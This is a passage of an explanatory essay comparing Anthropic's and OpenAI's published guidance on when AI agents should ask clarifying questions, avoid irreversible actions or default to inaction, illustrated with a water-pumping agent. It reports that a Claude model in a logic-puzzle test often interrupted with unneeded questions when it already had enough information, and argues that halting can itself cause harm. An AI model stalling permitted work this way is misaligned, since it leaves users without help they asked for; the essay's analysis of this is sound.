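Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity and should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants. But it says that unnecessary clarifying questions on simple agentic tasks make Claude annoying and less useful. It also tells Claude to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them.

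OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. This advice resembles the test for a necessarily optimal plan, since an agent whose best plan is the same under every assumption has less reason to ask. The *Model Spec* also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

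Both companies also discuss doing nothing, but neither makes it a general rule for unsettled trade-offs. OpenAI tells a model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict, and a manager's choice between pressure and money doesn't involve such rules. Anthropic calls stopping a "null action" that is rarely harmful, in a passage about Claude complying when Anthropic itself wants it to pause. If a pumping agent stopped the pumps while it waited for the manager, the taps on the hill would run dry.

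The advice on asking treats the user's intent as something the model might misread. It doesn't distinguish users who haven't stated a preference from users who have none, or explain what to do when a user answers a clarifying question with an honest "I don't know". Other guidance helps indirectly. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, which supports handing the choice back to the user. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority, so someone who changes their mind doesn't have to justify it.

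Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Claude Sonnet 5's errors in Li and colleagues' test may be an example, since the model often intervened when it already had enough information to act. However, the tasks were logic puzzles with a fixed set of permitted replies, so they don't show how often Claude would interrupt a manager during real work.
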